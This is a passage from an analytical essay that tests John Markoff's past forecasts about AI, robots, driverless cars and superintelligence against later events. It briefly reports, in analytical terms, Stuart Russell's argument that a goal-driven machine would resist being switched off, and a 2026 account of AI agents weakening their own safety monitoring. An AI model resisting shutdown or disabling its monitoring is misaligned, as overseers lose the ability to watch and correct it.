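These results refute Markoff's claim as a forecast of what machines could do. He had seen "no quick path to thinking machines", and machines reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad about nine years later. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and give the system feedback. The Olympiad results do not show that machines reason equally well about problems that lack such a test.

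Markoff's doubts about robots have held up better. In 2015 he questioned whether machines could soon work as waiters or flip hamburgers. By the time he spoke to Fortin, chatbots had arrived, but consumers still had few robots beyond the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Fortin adds that much work remained before a robot could safely give an old person a shower.

Physical skill has proved harder for machines than thinking, the reverse of what Markoff had expected. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted something like this in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that it is comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. DARPA had hoped that the robots in its 2015 finals would be about as competent as a two-year-old.

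### Are forecasters still too optimistic?

The recent record of AI forecasts looks different from the one Markoff described. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and subject experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were years too late. AI researchers were also revising their forecasts quickly. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

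A wrong guess about a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whether anyone can predict superintelligence. If a survey's forecast date moves 13 years in one year, that is a reason to distrust the new date too.

Experts' forecasts still differ by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is later but still before 2045. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

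Markoff wrote in 2016 that most researchers discount the idea of an intelligence explosion. That would be much harder to write today. *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?* (Marichal, 2026) mentions a recent report in which two of the three "godfathers of AI" and 20 other researchers predict that large teams of AI agents working on their own will cause such an explosion.

### "Absolutely zero"

Bishop asked Markoff whether machines would ever become sentient, self-aware beings with human emotions and a human level of consciousness. Markoff asked for a timeframe, and Bishop suggested 2045. Markoff answered "Zero", and then "Absolutely zero". He was speaking on stage and may not have meant it literally, but a literal probability of zero is a mistake. Under the usual rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the old odds by some factor, and zero multiplied by anything is still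 zero, so nothing that happened in the next thirty years could change the forecaster's mind.

His reasons did not fit the question either. He cited slow progress in cognition and the history of failed promises, which concern what machines can do, but Bishop had asked whether they would feel anything. A machine could have cognitive abilities without feelings. Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, denies that ChatGPT has an inner life but argues that it seems to know what it is talking about.

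Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so the question of whether machines have it may not have a clear answer even in 2045. A machine's statements about itself are weak evidence, since a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The *Technically Optimistic* episode mentions Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient after asking it about its feelings. Markoff said on the podcast that he worried about systems that "actually appear to be conscious and self-aware, even if they aren't", because people treat almost anything they interact with as if it were conscious.

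A machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, made this point against Michael Shermer, who had argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone resist people. Torres replied that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feelings, and that a heat-seeking missile does not need emotions to hit its target. Builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because the ants are in the way. On this view, the danger depends on a machine's capabilities and goals. The argument does not show that anyone will build a machine with harmful goals.

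Markoff separated autonomy from consciousness in simpler machines. Moments after giving his forecast, he told Bishop that autonomy was "another issue besides self-aware machines", and the autonomous weapons that worried him did not need to be conscious. He did not apply the same reasoning to superintelligence.

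## The design argument: do people decide what machines become?

The central claim of *Machines of Loving Grace* is that the people who design a machine choose whether it will replace humans or help them. This gave Markoff another reason not to fear superintelligence, because he thought machines would be whatever their designers made them.

### Two laboratories

In the early 1960s John McCarthy founded the Stanford AI Laboratory to build a machine with all the abilities of a person. Douglas Engelbart, working nearby at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wanted computers to help people think and work together, which he called intelligence augmentation (IA). The Pentagon paid for both laboratories, as Markoff (2024) recalled in *Two computer scientists, two visions*.

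In the Harper's extract, Markoff told the story through Bill Duvall, a programmer who took every programming course at Berkeley and dropped out after two years. SRI assigned him to the team building Shakey, a six-foot stack of sensors and motors on wheels. The team had the same ambition as McCarthy's separate laboratory. Shakey was supposed to reason about its surroundings, plan its own actions and carry them out, but it stood still for minutes before each move and often broke down or drained its batteries soon after starting.

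Down the hall, Engelbart's group was building the oN-Line System, or NLS, software meant to give a small team a "collective I.Q." higher than any member's. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, complained that Engelbart was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. Duvall liked Engelbart's idea and moved to his laboratory. On October 29, 1969, Duvall connected NLS to a computer in Los Angeles, making the first link over the network that became the Internet.

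Markoff saw an ethical difference between the two camps as well as a technical one, but inventions from one camp could end up serving the other's purpose. Shakey's designers developed the A* algorithm, a method of finding the shortest route between two places, and mapping software now uses their techniques to help people get around. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs, since one person with better tools may do the work of several. Markoff told Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots* about software that read legal documents better than $35-an-hour paralegals, a program that helps lawyers prepare cases but replaces the paralegals.

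In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff called it a paradox that the same technologies both extend people's abilities and displace them, and said he had wanted to solve this puzzle in his book. Designers have limited control over this, because the employer who buys the software also decides what happens to the staff.

### "A designer's choice"

Markoff told Bishop that machines do not design themselves and will not do so "in our lifetime", although many people believe they already do. He said people's relationship to machines would therefore be "a designer's choice". At Whitman College, he partly credited the idea to the computer scientist Alan Kay, who had said that whether machines become slaves, masters or partners is a design question. He also criticized Silicon Valley engineers who saw themselves as cogs in a wheel.

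At the end of the interview with Bishop, Markoff compared computers to hammers. He said that a hammer with a couple of billion transistors in it is "still a hammer", a tool with the qualities that people give it. He saw this as a reason for great optimism.

Markoff was making a moral claim, that engineers are responsible for what they build and cannot excuse themselves by calling the future inevitable, and a prediction, that machines will remain tools. The moral claim is sound, and would be even if superintelligence were five years away. The hammer analogy does little to support the prediction, because a hammer does not decide what to hit, and Markoff told Bishop in the same conversation that people were beginning to give machines the power to make decisions.

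Vinge had already rejected the comparison in 1993, when he wrote that the machine Good described would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of chimpanzees. Vinge was assuming that such a machine exists, and Markoff that it does not, so neither comparison can show who is right.

### The dangers Markoff accepted

Markoff worried about autonomy in ordinary software as well as in weapons that choose whom to kill. He agreed with Ben Shneiderman that a person must stay in the loop, and told Zicari that designers who leave people out risk "abdicating ethical responsibility". He thought the people warning about superintelligence exaggerated what AI could do, but he told Bishop it was good that they had raised the issue because it got people talking about autonomy. He told Robohub that he supported the efforts of Musk and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI,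 because autonomy was worth discussing whether or not machines were self-aware.

Markoff also worried that people would become dependent on machines. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, his 2015 essay for Edge, he wrote that the Romans let their Greek slaves do their thinking for them and soon could not think independently. He saw signs of something similar in research suggesting that people who rely on GPS become worse at remembering and reasoning about space. Algorithms were already choosing restaurants and even marriage partners. He wanted designers to make machines that work as colleagues instead of servants, and suggested a musical accompanist as the model.

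The story about Rome is an analogy, and losing one's sense of direction is very different from losing the ability to think. But dependence is a problem for the design argument because it can develop without any designer intending it. People can give up a skill gradually as they adopt one convenience after another, and once they have lost it, they cannot easily take the job back from the machine.

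### The case of self-driving cars

Markoff told Bishop that Google began letting employees commute in its self-driving cars in 2014. The cars drove themselves but handed control back when they could not handle a situation. Instruments showed that the employees were often distracted, and some fell asleep. A person who is asleep or playing a video game cannot take the wheel in a quarter of a second, and engineers call this the hand-off problem.

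Markoff had seen how little time a human supervisor might have to intervene. He once rode through Arizona in Stanley, a Stanford robot car, with its chief designer, Sebastian Thrun, who had a large red emergency button. When the car's sensors swept over a branch, the car went off the road and into a bush before Thrun could press the button.

Google decided that it could not solve the hand-off problem and built a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal for the passenger. The car had a soft foam front and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Toyota instead put $50 million into research at Stanford and MIT on cars that people would drive themselves, while a computer watched over them like a "guardian angel" and stepped in to correct mistakes. Markoff considered Google's car pure AI and Toyota's an example of IA, and he thought Toyota's plan was much more realistic.

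Bishop asked how likely it was that his four-year-old daughter would be driving or riding in a fully autonomous vehicle by the time she was old enough to drive, in 12 years, or about 2027. "My sense is zero", Markoff said. He cited unusual situations the cars could not handle, along with regulation and legal liability. But minutes earlier he had said that slow driverless cars might work in city centers, and he went on to allow for them on campuses and in retirement communities.

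The forecast failed before its date arrived. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars also use freeways, at speeds well above the 25 miles an hour Markoff had in mind.

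People still have a role in the system, however. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. Because the cars stop for this help, nobody has to wake up and take the wheel. Toyota has meanwhile moved closer to the approach Markoff thought less realistic. In April 2025 it announced that it would explore a partnership with Waymo, including ways to use Waymo's technology in cars that people own (Toyota, 2025).

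This history supports Markoff's view that designers have real choices, since Google and Toyota chose differently when faced with similar technology. It gives less support to his preference for keeping a person in the loop. Google's engineers found that a bored person couldn't be relied on for safety, so they had a safety reason to remove the driver's role. Markoff himself told PBS News Hour that robots never get distracted.

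### Who does the choosing?

Markoff raised one of the best objections to his own argument. He wrote in Harper's that companies choose technology largely for profit and efficiency, and that it would be "truly remarkable" if a Silicon Valley company gave up a profitable technology on ethical grounds. He called for "a new moral calculus" but did not explain how it would work. On PBS he said that if cost is the only question, there is no reason not to remove people.

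In his Edge essay, Markoff also warned that engineers might yet gain political power. The economist Thorstein Veblen predicted this about a century ago, reasoning that industry depended on their knowledge. Markoff conceded that it had not happened, but suggested that Veblen was merely early. A simpler explanation is that engineers usually work for someone else. An engineer who refuses to build a machine can be replaced, and a company that refuses may lose business to one that builds it. Vinge argued that the advantages of automation are so great that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

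Companies can sometimes profit from keeping human workers. Markoff told Robohub that Toyota had begun putting workers back on its assembly lines, because a fully automated line may be reliable but does not improve, while skilled workers notice ways to make it better. He also told Bishop that a machine could probably make a latte as well as a barista, but that customers go to coffee shops for human contact. The evidence did not justify his hopes for Momentum Machines, a San Francisco company developing an automated hamburger restaurant. Its founder planned to employ human hosts for two years each and support their schooling while they worked, a plan that depended on one employer's goodwill.

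Regulation is the better reply. When Zicari asked how to reconcile the interests of everyone involved in a new technology, Markoff answered, "This is why we have governments". Waymo, for example, needed approval from California's Public Utilities Commission in August 2026 to expand across 18 counties. A state can decide which cars use its roads, but it has much less control over what a laboratory in another country builds. Relying on regulation also changes Markoff's claim, because the choice no longer belongs mainly to designers and how good it is depends on the laws a society manages to pass and enforce.

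### Choosing the wrong goal

A free and well-meaning designer can still make a disastrous choice. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called the usual way of building AI "bad engineering". He explained that designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, but people cannot state everything they care about completely and correctly, and nothing in the objective protects what they leave out. His example was social media, where algorithms designed to maximize clicks learned to manipulate what users wanted. He thought this had greatly damaged democracy.

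Like Bostrom, Russell argued that such a machine would resist being switched off and that more intelligence would not correct its objective. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Markoff mentioned Bostrom's paperclip machine in 2024 as an illustration of AI's inability to reason about moral choices. Russell, by contrast, argues that a machine could fully understand that people object to its plan and still carry it out, because their objections are not part of its goal.

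Markoff could fairly reply that Russell has come around to his view. If the danger lies in how people design machines, people can remove it by designing them differently. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them. But with this reply, Markoff would lose the reassurance he drew from the hammer. Superintelligence would be an unsolved design problem, and people might not solve it in time even though they are the designers.

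Modern AI complicates the design argument because designers do not directly write most of a system's behavior. They choose the training data, the learning method and the measure of success, and the behavior develops during training. Markoff described an early example in Harper's, in which Google researchers in 2012 trained a vision system on 10 million images from YouTube videos and it learned to recognize cats without anyone writing a rule for doing so.

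The same process can produce behavior that no one wants. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Designers remain responsible because they can test for such behavior, retrain the system or decide not to release it. But they often learn what they have made only by studying it afterward, so they have less control over it than a toolmaker has over a hammer.

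### Augmentation as another road to the Singularity

Markoff treated augmentation as the safer alternative to AI, while Vinge thought it might be the quicker way to superhuman intelligence. Vinge called it intelligence amplification, also abbreviated IA, and considered it very likely to be "a much easier road" than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving on one should be easier than working out how it functions and building another from scratch. In 1993 he thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended research on teams of people and computers, including teams in chess tournaments, and on direct links between brains and machines.

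Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but he did not. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

Markoff had a partial answer, because the augmentation he admired was much more modest. People using a mouse or a word processor still think at human speed. He told Zicari that people should be very cautious about building cyborgs, especially with devices that extend the mind, and in 2024 he recommended "removable interfaces" so that people could decide when to use AI. Removable interfaces would rule out the closest mergers of brain and computer that Vinge imagined. They would do little to prevent dependence, since drivers who can switch off GPS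 may still need it to find their way.

By then Markoff himself was less sure of the contrast. He suggested that the real effect of recent AI might come from "some strange amalgam" of AI and IA that was already changing what it means to be human. If the two are merging, telling designers to choose augmentation gives them less guidance than it seemed to in 2015.

### Are machines designing themselves?

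Markoff's argument depends most on his claim that machines will not design themselves in our lifetime. When he argues that people will stay in control because they design the machines, he assumes that no intelligence explosion will begin, an assumption Good and Vinge disputed.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reported that AI's share of new code at Google had risen from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. But writing code is only part of design, which also means deciding what to build and judging whether it works. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. It had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

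The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI is helping more while the remaining problems get harder. Markoff's description of the present has still become less accurate. People direct most of the work, but they apparently neither steered nor contributed to about 12 percent of DeepMind's code changes.

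Economists have found that the human part of the work can limit the gains from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains from AI coding tools shrank before they reached released software. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, the standard formula implies that even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 percent.

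That would prevent an explosion only as long as people had to do part of the job, and AI companies are trying to teach machines to do that part too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, defend human choice more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Markoff, they reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect even very capable AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations need time to adopt it and to learn what it can safely do. They also distinguish capability from power, since a system may be extremely good at a task and still have only the access and authority that people give it. They therefore expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

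This argument is stronger than the one about the hammer because it allows for highly capable machines and explains how people might control them. It is weakest when applied to AI laboratories. A hospital or a bank may take years to trust a new system, but at Google the share of new code written by AI tripled in about 18 months. An intelligence explosion would begin in a company like that, where the people deciding how much authority to give the machines are also competing to build better ones.
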